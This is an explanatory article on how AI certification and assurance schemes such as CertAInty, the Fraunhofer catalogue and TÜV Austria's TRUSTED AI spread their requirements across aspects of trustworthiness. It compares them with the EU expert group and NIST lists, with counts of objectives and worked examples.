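# How AI certification and assurance schemes cover the different aspects of trustworthiness

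## What does an AI certificate attest, and what are the aspects of trustworthiness?

In AI certification, an independent body checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against written requirements and issues a certificate if the evidence satisfies them. Certification is much older in aerospace, food safety and medical devices. For AI, the requirements are usually meant to ensure trustworthiness, which scheme designers break down into components such as human oversight, transparency, reliability, safety and cybersecurity. Different authors call these dimensions, pillars, principles, characteristics or aspects.

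A certification scheme is the set of written requirements, assessment rules and decision procedures that a body uses to issue certificates. Its coverage is the range of aspects it addresses, and the number of requirements and amount of evidence for each. Its balance is how that coverage is spread across the aspects, judged against a stated yardstick. This spread is often uneven. For example, CertAInty, a scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe in *AI Assessment in Practice*, has 62 objectives for human oversight and two for safety.

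### Certification, audit and self-assessment

Most of the vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies that publish jointly, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) uses its title as the umbrella term for demonstrating that an object fulfils stated requirements. The object can be a product, process, service, management system, claim, person or organisation. One way to do this is testing, in which a tester determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure, such as measuring an image classifier's error rate on a fixed collection of images. An audit is broader, because the auditor gathers all the relevant information and evaluates objectively how far the object fulfils the requirements. Tests and audits can both be done without issuing a certificate.

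Unlike these activities, certification ends with an outsider vouching for the result. ISO/IEC sorts assessment activities by who performs them. The provider's own checks are first-party, checks by a customer or someone else with a user interest are second-party, and checks by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest are third-party. A consultant who audits a provider on its behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. In a draft revision of its guide to conformity assessment schemes, ISO/IEC (2025) calls a formal statement that a product fulfils the requirements a declaration when the product's provider makes it and a certification when a third party does.

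Self-assessment is a first-party activity. It may lead to a declaration, or its results may stay inside the organisation. Assurance is the widest of these terms and covers any activity that gives others justified confidence in claims about an AI system, including audits, tests and certification. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the CDEI, a UK government body, draws on conversations with experts in fields such as cybersecurity, aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently one of the last governance tools to mature in those fields, because it depends on principles, standards and assessment techniques that have to develop first.

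A typical scheme involves four parties:

- The scheme owner develops and maintains the scheme. A government authority or a trade association can play this part, and so can the certification body itself.
- The applicant provides the system or organisation under assessment and supplies information about it.
- The certification body assesses the evidence, decides, and issues or refuses the certificate.
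- The accreditation body assesses the certification body, and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

Applicants often contribute more than documents to an evaluation. Under CertAInty, the applicant first rates its own system as minimal, limited or high risk, using the EU AI Act's categories, and the certifier then verifies the rating. The rating determines how rigorous the rest of the evaluation will be.

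According to the ISO/IEC draft, a certificate conveys assurance that the object fulfils the specified requirements, which is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If a scheme has no requirement on fairness, its certificate therefore carries no information about fairness, even if the word "trustworthy" appears on it. A specified requirement can be as precise as a measured value or as general as "safe to use", and a certificate against a general requirement depends heavily on the assessor's judgement.

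If scheme owners let assessors choose the activities, two certificates from the same scheme can be based on quite different checks. Very detailed rules make the checks consistent, but according to the draft, they can also limit which systems the scheme applies to and delay improvements to it. Such delays are a considerable drawback for AI because the technology changes so quickly.

Some requirements come from the scheme owner, others from published standards or from law. In the European Union, harmonised standards link published standards to law. They are European standards that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. An organisation that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

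### Products, processes and management systems

An AI certificate can attest properties of the product itself or the quality of the process used to manufacture, develop or implement it. *Certification of AI systems*, a November 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel from the German expert platform Plattform Lernende Systeme, calls these product certification and process certification. Good processes can prevent malfunctions, so process certification gives some indirect evidence about the product. The white paper nonetheless recommended either product certification or a mixture of the two for AI, not process certification alone.

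A management-system certificate attests that an organisation has the required processes for managing its AI work. It does not attest the properties of any one AI system. The best-known standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) lists certification against such management standards as one of three dimensions of AI certification, along with certification against trustworthiness criteria and conformity testing of the AI components themselves.

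The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes these objects with an example from another field. A single scheme can cover both a company's environmental management system and the recycled material in one of its products, but it needs separate requirements for each. It can even end in certification for the management system and only a declaration by the company for the product. The same distinction applies to AI. A bank might hold a certificate showing that it has a working procedure for reviewing its models for bias, but a loan applicant could not learn from it how often the bank's credit-scoring model makes mistakes, or about whom.

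Product certificates can become outdated. In the simplest type of product scheme that ISO/IEC describes, the certification body examines one or more samples and certifies the product type, but its attestation does not cover items that the manufacturer makes later. Other types add surveillance, meaning repeated checks that keep the certificate valid. An AI system can change through retraining or a software update while keeping the same name, so a scheme has to state how much change it allows before requiring a new assessment. Heesen and colleagues recommended regular recertification for systems that continue to learn in use.

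### Where the lists of aspects come from

Many European schemes trace their aspects to a group of experts that the European Commission set up in June 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a public consultation on a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements that an AI system should meet:

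1. human agency and oversight, so that people can decide for themselves and keep control of the system
2. technical robustness and safety, which also takes in security, accuracy and reliability
3. privacy and data governance, including the quality of the data
4. transparency, with explanations suited to the people who receive them
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, which includes access for people with disabilities
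6. societal and environmental well-being, with later generations in view
7. accountability, including audits and a way for people to seek redress

The guidelines came with a trial checklist. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the group published the final version in July 2020. ALTAI turns each requirement into questions for developers and deployers of AI. The questions on human oversight, for example, distinguish between a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision cycle; a human on the loop, who can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation; and a human in command, who oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it. They also cover whether these people have had specific training, and whether there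 is a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The security questions include whether the organisation has red-teamed the system, that is, had people attack it to find its weaknesses.

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment tool from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, does not guarantee that a system assessed with it complies with the seven requirements. Organisations can pick the elements relevant to their system and add others as they see fit. This flexibility suits internal reflection but not certification, because two applicants could answer different questions and receive the same certificate. A certification scheme that borrows the seven headings still has to write its own fixed requirements under them.

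The main American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It also has seven entries, which it calls characteristics. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, trustworthy systems are:

- valid and reliable, performing as their intended use requires
- safe, so that they do not endanger people, property or the environment
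- secure and resilient, able to withstand attacks and unexpected events
- accountable and transparent, with information about them open to the people who deal with them
- explainable and interpretable, so that users can make sense of an output
- privacy-enhanced, for example through techniques that strip identifying details from data
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics on this list. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, a privacy technique may reduce accuracy where data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret.

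NIST is revising the American list. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The seven characteristics above come from version 1.0.

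Both lists have seven entries, but the entries do not match one to one. Specialists compare such documents with a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one document to those of another and shows which have no match. The table below compares whole aspects rather than individual requirements, and adds the CertAInty scheme.

| Subject | High-Level Expert Group on AI | NIST | Forster and colleagues (CertAInty) |
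|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Own aspect, "valid and reliable" | Own aspect, "reliability" |
| Safety | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Own aspect | Own aspect |
| Security | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Own aspect, with resilience | Own aspect |
| Human oversight | Own aspect, with human agency | No aspect of its own | Own aspect |
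| Explainability | Part of transparency | Own aspect, with interpretability | Part of transparency |
| Accountability | Own aspect | Shares an aspect with transparency | No aspect of its own |
| Privacy | Shares an aspect with data governance | Own aspect | Planned |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Own aspect | No aspect of its own | No aspect of its own |

The lists differ most in how they group the technical aspects. The European group put reliability, safety and security under one heading, while NIST spread them over three. Forster and colleagues started from the European list but split that heading into its three parts to track objectives more precisely. They included robustness, the ability to keep performing under disturbances, in reliability.

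These boundaries affect how many requirements are counted under each aspect. ALTAI places the stop button under human oversight, while NIST treats the ability to shut a system down as one of its practical approaches to safety. A scheme owner could therefore list such a requirement under either aspect without making the system any more or less safe. Adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to make a model fail, raise the same difficulty. NIST discusses them under security, whereas CertAInty discusses them under both security and reliability, where it treats them as a matter of robustness. So a low count for an aspect may mean that there is a real gap or only that the relevant requirements are listed under another heading, and readers have to check the requirements themselves to tell which.

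### From an aspect to a piece of evidence

An aspect such as reliability is too broad to check directly, so Forster and colleagues divide each aspect into objectives, which state what the applicant must achieve. Each objective has one or more means of compliance (MOCs), which are the accepted ways of showing that the applicant has achieved it. The applicant produces evidence for each MOC, and the certifier assesses that evidence.

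One of their published examples concerns performance metrics. The objective is that the applicant should define metrics for evaluating the system's performance and reliability. It has three MOCs:

1. Define a suitable set of metrics for each high-level task.
2. Define the expected performance on the training, validation and test data sets.
3. Justify the selection of metrics comprehensively.

Skin-lesion classification was one of the two applications on which the researchers tried out their methods. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 test images show a malignant lesion. A useless model that labels every image benign is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95 percent, but its sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that it detects, is zero. Under the third MOC, an applicant would struggle to justify accuracy as the only metric but could much more easily justify sensitivity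 together with a measure of false alarms.

The second MOC calls for expected values on three sets of data. Developers fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep the test data aside for a final check. Our imaginary applicant might expect a sensitivity of 96 percent on the training images, 93 percent on the validation set and 92 percent on the test set. If the sensitivity later measured on the test set was only 70 percent, the certifier would have reason to suspect that the model had memorised its training images and would do poorly on new patients.

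The evidence for this objective would be a list of metrics, a table of expected values and a written justification, all of which an applicant could produce before measuring anything. As worded, the three MOCs also contain no minimum value, so the applicant sets its own. That is understandable in a scheme meant for many kinds of system, since no single figure would suit both a skin-lesion classifier and a vehicle detector, and NIST likewise leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. But the ISO/IEC draft recommends that scheme owners express requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances, wherever this is applicable. The metrics objective falls short of that recommendation, and the measurement itself has to come from elsewhere in the scheme.

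CertAInty's MOCs come in three kinds. Process means are procedures that the applicant must have in place for development, verification or management. Documentation means are records, kept among other things so that an auditor can later reconstruct what happened. Technical methods are procedures that someone must apply to the model or its data. A single objective can combine these kinds, as a second published objective, on explainability, does. One of its MOCs calls for a document describing the methods that the applicant uses to explain the system, suited to the people who will receive the explanations. Another involves examining the model itself. For a linear regression model, the applicant has to specify which attributes mattered most to a decision, for example by finding the largest coefficient in absolute terms.

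It also matters who applies a technical method. Forster and colleagues built a software pipeline that developers can use to track their own compliance and certifiers can use to test a client's model. A test result from the developer is first-party evidence, even when it supports a third-party certificate. ISO/IEC therefore advises scheme owners to specify whether and under what conditions a certification body may accept results produced before the assessment began.

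Finally, the certifier has to turn many separate findings into one decision. Schemes can grade failures as minor, major or critical and give applicants time to correct them, but the certifier eventually either issues the certificate or does not. Combining the assessments of separate aspects into one judgement is called risk aggregation, and Forster and colleagues observe that many frameworks still lack a widely accepted method for it.

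## How does the CertAInty scheme divide its requirements?

Forster and colleagues report how many objectives and MOCs CertAInty has under each aspect of trustworthiness. Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) developed the scheme with CertX, a Swiss certification company. According to ZHAW's public project record, *certAInty*, the project ran from November 2022 to December 2024 and had a budget of 753,657 Swiss francs. Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, paid part of the budget.

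CertX already had experience with two of the aspects. The Swiss Accreditation Service accredited the company in February 2020 to certify functional safety and cybersecurity, according to HEIA-FR, an engineering school in Fribourg. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor stopping a machine when someone reaches into it. Safety and cybersecurity also have the fewest objectives in CertAInty. Forster and colleagues do not connect this to CertX's accreditation, but a CertX customer could seek a separate certificate for functional safety or cybersecurity.

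The objectives and MOCs come from 38 documents, which the team chose when many AI regulations and standards were still unfinished. They include EU legislation, standards from ISO/IEC and from the engineering association IEEE, guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and a German roadmap for AI standardisation. The number of objectives on each topic probably depends partly on how extensively these documents cover it. Forster and colleagues do not report how many objectives each document supplied.

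### The counts for each aspect

The table shows the counts for the five aspects and for a group of general objectives that apply to several aspects. The shares and ratios are calculated from these counts.

| Aspect | Objectives | Share of objectives | MOCs | Share of MOCs | MOCs per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 3.6% | 14 | 5.4% | 2.8 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 44.6% | 65 | 25.0% | 1.0 |
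| Transparency | 29 | 20.9% | 53 | 20.4% | 1.8 |
| Reliability | 36 | 25.9% | 105 | 40.4% | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2 | 1.4% | 6 | 2.3% | 3.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3.6% | 17 | 6.5% | 3.4 |
| Total | 139 | 100% | 260 | 100% | 1.9 |

Human oversight has the most objectives, about 45 percent of the total, but only 25 percent of the MOCs, or roughly one per objective. If every objective has at least one MOC, at least 59 of the 62 human oversight objectives have exactly one. Reliability has the most MOCs, 40 percent of the total, and 26 percent of the objectives, or almost three MOCs per objective. Across all aspects other than human oversight, the average is 2.5 MOCs per objective.

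Human oversight has 31 times as many objectives as safety and about 11 times as many MOCs. But the two safety objectives average three MOCs each, about the same as reliability objectives, and cybersecurity has the most MOCs per objective in the table. The team may have written broad objectives for these aspects and narrow ones for human oversight. For example, a scheme owner could split one objective on preventing unauthorised access into separate objectives for user accounts, network connections and model files without requiring more of the applicant.

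MOCs also vary in how much work they involve. The three MOCs of the performance-metrics objective described earlier are steps, and an applicant has to complete all of them. The explainability objective has four MOCs, but three of them concern models whose workings people can inspect directly, such as decision trees and linear regressions, and would be of little use to an applicant with a deep neural network. The number of MOCs that apply to any one system can therefore be well below 260.

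The totals are also somewhat uncertain. The team keeps the scheme in Jira, a program for managing projects and requirements, where each entry has a main category and can have additional ones. An objective listed under human oversight may therefore also concern safety. Forster and colleagues do not state whether they counted an objective with two categories once or twice. If they counted it twice, the scheme has fewer than 139 distinct objectives.

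Each entry in Jira also has a risk level and a phase of the system's life. The phases run from risk assessment and design, through data management and training, to verification and operation. Forster and colleagues give counts only by aspect. A breakdown by phase would show whether the scheme puts more weight on how developers build a system or on how it behaves in use.

### What the objectives ask for

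Forster and colleagues give no example of the five general objectives, but an earlier framework by four of the ZHAW researchers gives some idea of what they might contain. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) treats two subjects as common to all aspects. One is change during operation, which can occur because the model continues to train on new data or because laws, social values or hardware change. The other is auditability, meaning that the applicant documents the system's development, functioning and training data well enough for an outsider to check them.

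Human oversight objectives concern the mechanisms through which people monitor and control a system, their continued ability to make decisions themselves, and the traceability of the AI component's decisions. What is appropriate depends on how much the system does alone. Forster and colleagues use four levels of human involvement, two of which share their names with levels in ALTAI. Brunner and colleagues define the four as follows:

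- Human control: the AI only assists. A person takes part in every decision and starts the next step on the basis of the AI's output.
- Human-in-the-loop: the AI acts partly on its own but needs a person to operate it or confirm its decisions.
- Human-on-the-loop: under normal conditions the AI acts alone. A person makes the decision in exceptional situations and can override it at any time.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the AI handles all situations alone, including errors and unexpected events. The user decides only whether to use it and gives it general commands, such as the destination of an autonomous vehicle.

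The level depends on the use as well as the model. A skin-lesion classifier that gives a dermatologist a second opinion on each patient would be at the first level. If a clinic let the same classifier dismiss harmless cases automatically while a doctor watched for mistakes, it would be at the third level.

The counts make the boundary between human oversight and safety look clearer than it is. The earlier framework, by Brunner and colleagues, treats limiting a system's autonomy when it leaves its normal state as part of safety, which became the smallest aspect of CertAInty. The later paper, by Forster and colleagues, describes the same task under human oversight, the largest aspect. It is not clear how many objectives this affects, but the number of safety objectives, two, is a poor guide to how much the scheme does to prevent harm.

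The transparency objectives cover three audiences: users, people affected by the system, and experts, including developers, providers, auditors and authorities. For users and affected people, the applicant has to choose suitable explanation methods, document and justify the choice based on the audience's qualifications, and have a way of dealing with users' questions. Both statistical tests and human reviewers should evaluate the explanations. The objectives for experts are more technical, as experts need to be able to validate the system's decisions, trace how it reached them and reproduce its outputs. Brunner and colleagues add that experts should be able to find the causes of errors and systematic weaknesses in the model.

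*A framework for assessing and certifying explainability of health-oriented AI systems* (Denzel, Brunner et al., 2023) illustrates these differences with a skin-lesion classifier that has four stakeholders: the patient, the dermatologist, the developers and the authorities. The dermatologist may need a local explanation, which covers a single decision. For instance, it could show that the model classified a lesion as malignant because of its asymmetric shape or irregular colour. The developers and authorities may also need a global explanation, which covers the model's overall behaviour.

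Three published transparency objectives guide applicants towards such explanations. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues describe them as defining the stakeholders, then the criteria for transparency, and finally suitable methods. The choice of stakeholders determines much of the work in the other two steps. In the paper's example, again a skin-lesion classifier, the stakeholders are physicians and the developer, and no longer include the patient. Under the MOC, applicants are to consider all relevant stakeholders and document their choice, so a certifier would have to judge whether leaving out the patient was reasonable.

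Reliability objectives start from the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions under which a system should work safely and effectively. For an autonomous vehicle, the domain might be highways on clear days. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues divide reliability into four areas. The regular case covers small disturbances that the developer expects, and the robustness case covers large ones. The out-of-domain case covers inputs from outside the application area, where the system may fail and the main task is to catch errors. The fourth area, uncertainty estimation, covers how confident the system should be in its outputs.

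One of the reliability objectives requires the applicant to quantify, where possible, its coverage of the boundary of the application area, and to set target ranges for that coverage. Another, listed in Denzel and colleagues' table of examples, requires verification of the trained model within its operational design domain. Its MOCs call for tests on ideal data, then on data with sensor noise, unusual lighting or other edge cases, and combinations of these. The applicant must therefore run tests as well as provide documentation, and these tests supply some of the measurement that the performance-metrics objective lacks.

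The scheme links such objectives to a catalogue of technical methods. Billeter and colleagues identified more than 55 metrics and 95 methods for reliability, and selected 35 metrics and 50 methods for trials. Forster and colleagues repeat these figures for reliability, but elsewhere in their paper they say that 95 methods also cover transparency, safety and security. The difference matters because, if all 95 are for reliability, the catalogue has no methods for testing the other aspects.

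Forster and colleagues give the aims for safety and cybersecurity, but not the wording of the objectives. The aim for safety is to minimise harm to people and the environment through mechanisms that correct unexpected behaviour. The aim for cybersecurity is to protect the system against unauthorised access, modification and destruction, which involves controlling access, preserving the integrity of the data and the model, and keeping the system available during an attack.

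### How the counts changed

The first version of CertAInty, which Billeter and colleagues described at a conference in 2024, covered only transparency and reliability, where technical checks were easier to automate. It had 29 objectives and 100 MOCs for transparency, and 44 objectives and 156 MOCs for reliability. Billeter and colleagues also planned to cover safety and "autonomy and control" (which Forster and colleagues call human oversight). Cybersecurity later became a separate aspect.

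In another 2024 conference paper from the same team, Denzel and colleagues report a different count of more than 230 objectives and about 250 MOCs, which they do not divide by aspect.

| | Billeter and colleagues | Denzel and colleagues | Forster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 29 objectives, 100 MOCs | Not given | 29 objectives, 53 MOCs |
| Reliability | 44 objectives, 156 MOCs | Not given | 36 objectives, 105 MOCs |
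| All other objectives | None | Not given | 74 objectives, 102 MOCs |
| Total objectives | 73 | More than 230 | 139 |
| Total MOCs | 256 | About 250 | 260 |

The three MOC totals are close, but the objective totals are not. The count of more than 230 objectives is over three times the total for the first version and far above the total for the later one. The team does not explain the discrepancy in any of the three papers. Denzel and colleagues' figures give about one MOC per objective, while Billeter and colleagues' give 3.5. Anyone who cites the size of CertAInty should therefore say which paper the number comes from.

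Between the first version and the later one, the scheme grew from two aspects to five, but the total number of MOCs rose by only four. The new aspects and the general objectives added 102 MOCs, while transparency and reliability together lost 98. Transparency kept the same number of objectives but lost almost half of its MOCs. Forster and colleagues do not say whether the team deleted these MOCs, merged them or moved them to other aspects, so the lower number does not necessarily mean the scheme now demands less evidence of transparency.

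Merging objectives could reduce their number without losing content, as the wording of one objective shows. In the first version, the applicant had to define performance metrics "for the regular case". The later version omits that phrase, so the objective can also apply to the robustness case, for which Billeter and colleagues also list performance metrics. The team's definition of an MOC has also changed slightly. Billeter and colleagues count metrics as one kind of MOC, along with processes, documentation and methods. Forster and colleagues count only the other three as MOCs and treat criteria and metrics as refinements of an objective. Comparisons between the versions are therefore approximate.

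### Aspects still to come

In a preprint of their paper, Forster and colleagues name eight aspects of trustworthiness, of which the scheme covered five. Of the other three, data governance was to come next, followed by fairness and privacy.

The ZHAW researchers already had draft requirements for data, fairness and privacy. Brunner and colleagues ask applicants to make sure that their data sets are complete, correct and free of bias, and that they cover the application area. The fairness requirements apply to both the input and the output of a system. An applicant would identify groups that the system could disadvantage, choose a concept of fairness that suits the application, and measure how well the system meets it. The applicant would then test the system on unseen data and continue to monitor fairness once it was in operation. For privacy, an applicant would document risks such as the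 re-identification of people in a data set or the disclosure of business information.

Some of this overlaps with reliability. Billeter and colleagues list an assessment of data coverage in three of their four reliability areas, so a certifier who follows the scheme would already check whether the data represent the intended application. Nothing on that list covers whether the system treats different groups of people equally. A hiring system, for example, could perform consistently under every condition its developer expects and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

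Later descriptions of the scheme disagree about what it covers. *certAInty*, a 2025 poster by Denzel, Forster and colleagues, includes data governance and fairness among the properties that the scheme can assess. It is unclear how many objectives these aspects now have, because the poster gives no counts. ZHAW's announcement of the finished framework names only four dimensions: reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, and safety. Neither the poster nor the announcement lists privacy.

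### How CertX uses the scheme

CertAInty is a template that CertX, or another certification body, can copy for each customer. The certifier selects the objectives relevant to the customer's system and assesses the system only against those, so the mix of requirements behind a certificate can differ from the proportions in the full scheme. For example, a simple advisory tool might need only some of the human oversight objectives, which would raise the share of the other aspects. A reader of the certificate would need the list of selected objectives to know how balanced the assessment was.

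CertX now bases its services on the framework, according to ZHAW, and offers independent evaluations of AI systems in Switzerland. In December 2024, the month the CertAInty project ended, SGS (2024), a large testing and certification group, announced that it was acquiring CertX, which then had ten employees. In March 2026, SGS (2026) said it was extending CertX's expertise in AI, cybersecurity and functional safety throughout its global network.

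SGS's *Data & Artificial Intelligence* advertises technical evaluations by CertX for fields such as healthcare, industrial machinery and financial services. It refers to the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and three ISO/IEC documents on the life cycle of AI systems, bias, and the robustness of neural networks, but does not mention CertAInty. The reference to bias suggests that CertX now assesses at least part of fairness, whether through CertAInty or separately.

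CertX is also working on automating parts of an assessment. In July 2026, SGS (2026) described a system, developed with CertX, that helps convert laws, standards and certification requirements into machine-readable form. AI then helps match an applicant's documents to the requirements and identify missing evidence and gaps in coverage. Human experts make the final decision. Such a system can only find gaps relative to the requirements it contains.

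## How do other certification schemes divide theirs?

CertAInty has 62 objectives for human oversight and two for safety, and few other schemes publish counts as detailed. Schemes that do publish such counts use different units, such as risk areas, measures or controls. Some catalogues cover most aspects of trustworthiness, while other schemes certify only a few. Management-system standards set requirements for an organisation rather than for any one AI system.

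### Six dimensions in the Fraunhofer catalogue

One of the most detailed public catalogues comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues present it in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the English translation of a text from July 2021. Developers can use the catalogue to document a system, and assessors to examine one. It has no rules for issuing certificates, so a certification body would have to add its own.

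The team adapted its six dimensions from the seven requirements of the High-Level Expert Group on AI and divided the dimensions into 19 risk areas. Each area groups risks that similar measures can reduce.

| Dimension | Risk areas | What the risk areas concern |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2 | Discrimination learned during development; later changes |
| Autonomy and control | 2 | Division of tasks between people and AI; informing and empowering people |
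| Transparency | 4 | Users and affected people; experts; auditability; later changes |
| Reliability | 5 | Standard cases; robustness; catching errors; uncertainty; later changes |
| Safety and security | 3 | Functional safety; integrity and availability; later changes |
| Data protection | 3 | Personal data; business information; later changes |
| Total | 19 | |

The first four reliability areas correspond closely to the four in CertAInty, but risk areas are distributed much more evenly across dimensions than CertAInty's objectives are across aspects. Reliability has two and a half times as many risk areas as the smallest dimensions, whereas CertAInty's largest aspect has 31 times as many objectives as its smallest. This is partly because risk areas are broad headings, and every dimension needs at least one, however few requirements come under it.

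Five of the 19 risk areas cover changes after the system goes into operation. These changes include concept drift, in which outside conditions change, and model drift, in which the model itself changes because it continues to learn. An example of concept drift is a new law that might stop insurers from charging men and women different premiums. Autonomy and control is the only dimension without a risk area for such changes, although its measure on human supervision refers to the monitoring in the other dimensions.

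Within each risk area, the developer or assessor first analyses the risks and sets objectives. Criteria then define how to tell whether the system achieves the objectives, and measures reduce the risks or show through testing that they are under control. Each measure calls for documentation, a test report, a description of a process, or a combination of these, much like CertAInty's three kinds of MOC. Counting the entries in two of the dimensions gives the following figures:

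| | Fairness | Autonomy and control |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 4 | 4 |
| Measures | 12 | 9 |
| Measures that call for a test report | 4 | 0 |
| Measures that call for a process | 5 | 3 |
| Measures that call for documentation only | 5 | 6 |

Two of the fairness measures call for both a test report and a process, so they appear in two rows.

Human oversight has no more criteria than fairness here, partly because the team wrote broad criteria. A single criterion on information for users and affected people has five main points and more than a dozen sub-points. For example, people should know that an AI system is in use, how to complain and what happens if the system is shut down. Users should also have a manual that is reviewed at least once a year. CertAInty's developers may have turned such points into separate objectives, which would help explain why their list for human oversight is so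 much longer.

For the shutdown measures, for example, the developer documents scenarios in which a shutdown would be necessary, who would carry it out, how the organisation would make up for the outage, and what it would cost compared with leaving the system running. None of this requires a test report under autonomy and control. But the measures refer to related ones under functional safety, so the zero in the table applies only to autonomy and control.

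### Who sets the required performance?

Poretschkin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds because they wanted the catalogue to work for all kinds of machine-learning applications. A threshold that suits one application would be too low or too restrictive for another. They illustrate this with the BLEU score, which compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. A German roadmap for AI standards recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

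Developers therefore choose their own metrics and target ranges and have to justify them. For fairness, the catalogue lists 19 possible definitions, and the choice of definition can decide the result. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of the men and 375 of the women are qualified. A hiring system invites 80 percent of the qualified people of each sex (400 men and 300 women) and nobody else.

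One definition on the list requires equal acceptance rates. The system accepts 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, so it would miss a target that allows a gap of at most five percentage points. Another definition, equal opportunity, compares how often the system wrongly rejects qualified people. That rate is 20 percent for both sexes, so the system would meet the same target. No measurement can show whether the developer chose the right definition, so an assessor has to judge that.

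The testing and certification company TÜV Austria takes a firmer position on performance in its TRUSTED AI scheme. It has been developing the scheme's audit catalogue with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019, according to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025). The catalogue's three pillars are secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Human oversight and transparency don't have their own pillars, so any requirements on them have to fit under one of these three.

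At the centre of the functional requirements is what Schweighofer and colleagues call functional trustworthiness. It requires three things:

1. a precise statistical definition of the application domain, meaning the population of cases on which the system will work
2. minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk and include all the functional properties that can be measured
3. a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain

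The statistics start from a model's expected loss, R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], where x is an input, y is the correct output, f(x) is the model's output, and L measures how bad the difference between the two outputs is. E is the average over all cases in the domain. Nobody can calculate this average directly, because most of the cases lie in the future, but it can be estimated from a sample the developers did not use to build the model.

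When a certifier judges a test result, the size of the sample matters too. In an invented example, a skin-lesion classifier must detect at least 90 percent of malignant lesions, and it detects 93 percent in the test. If the test used 100 malignant lesions, a classifier that really detects only 90 percent would do at least this well about one time in five, so the result would be weak evidence. With 400 lesions, it would do so only about one time in 40, so the same result would be stronger evidence.

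The result also holds only for the domain the sample came from. If all the images came from one clinic's camera, the test would not show how well the classifier works with another camera. Defining the domain is therefore a separate requirement, as it is under CertAInty's reliability objectives.

TÜV Austria's auditors then check, among other things, the development team's competence, how data is collected and how the system is monitored in operation. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria, the university and a software research centre, now markets the scheme. Its September press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), lists robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use among the subjects assessed. Customers can start with a gap analysis and a technical inspection before TÜV Austria decides on certification.

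### What an assessment can leave out

A scheme that lists many dimensions may not assess all of them in depth. Under the Fraunhofer method, each dimension is first rated low, medium or high according to the damage a failure could cause. If the rating is low, the assessor does not examine that dimension any further. Reliability can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if errors did not matter at all, a system that produced random outputs would do just as well.

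A system that predicts machine failures would typically have a low rating for fairness, and one that recognises bird calls would have a low rating for autonomy and control. The catalogue lists a face-recognition system that controls access to a building as an example of low transparency needs, because a guard can check a person's face without knowing which features misled the system. But that system would need at least a medium rating for fairness, since its outputs concern people. Two systems can therefore pass an assessment under this catalogue after being assessed on quite different dimensions.

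The catalogue also excludes some subjects for every system. It focuses on risks specific to AI and is meant to supplement existing standards, so it leaves out analyses of code quality and hardware security. Nor does it cover safety and security risks that exist even when the AI works without error. For example, an industrial robot's arm might be strong enough to injure a worker even if its vision system never makes a mistake. An assessor would need a conventional machine-safety standard to evaluate that risk. A short list of safety requirements in an AI catalogue can make sense if another assessment covers the rest, but the certificate should then identify that assessment.

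Other exclusions leave larger gaps. The catalogue does not address how AI components interact, and assessors can only examine them separately. Under autonomy and control, it excludes the loss of professional skills through reliance on AI and cases where responsibility for a decision is unclear. Poretschkin and colleagues regard these two as higher-level issues, which is reasonable for a product assessment, but both affect whether human oversight works.

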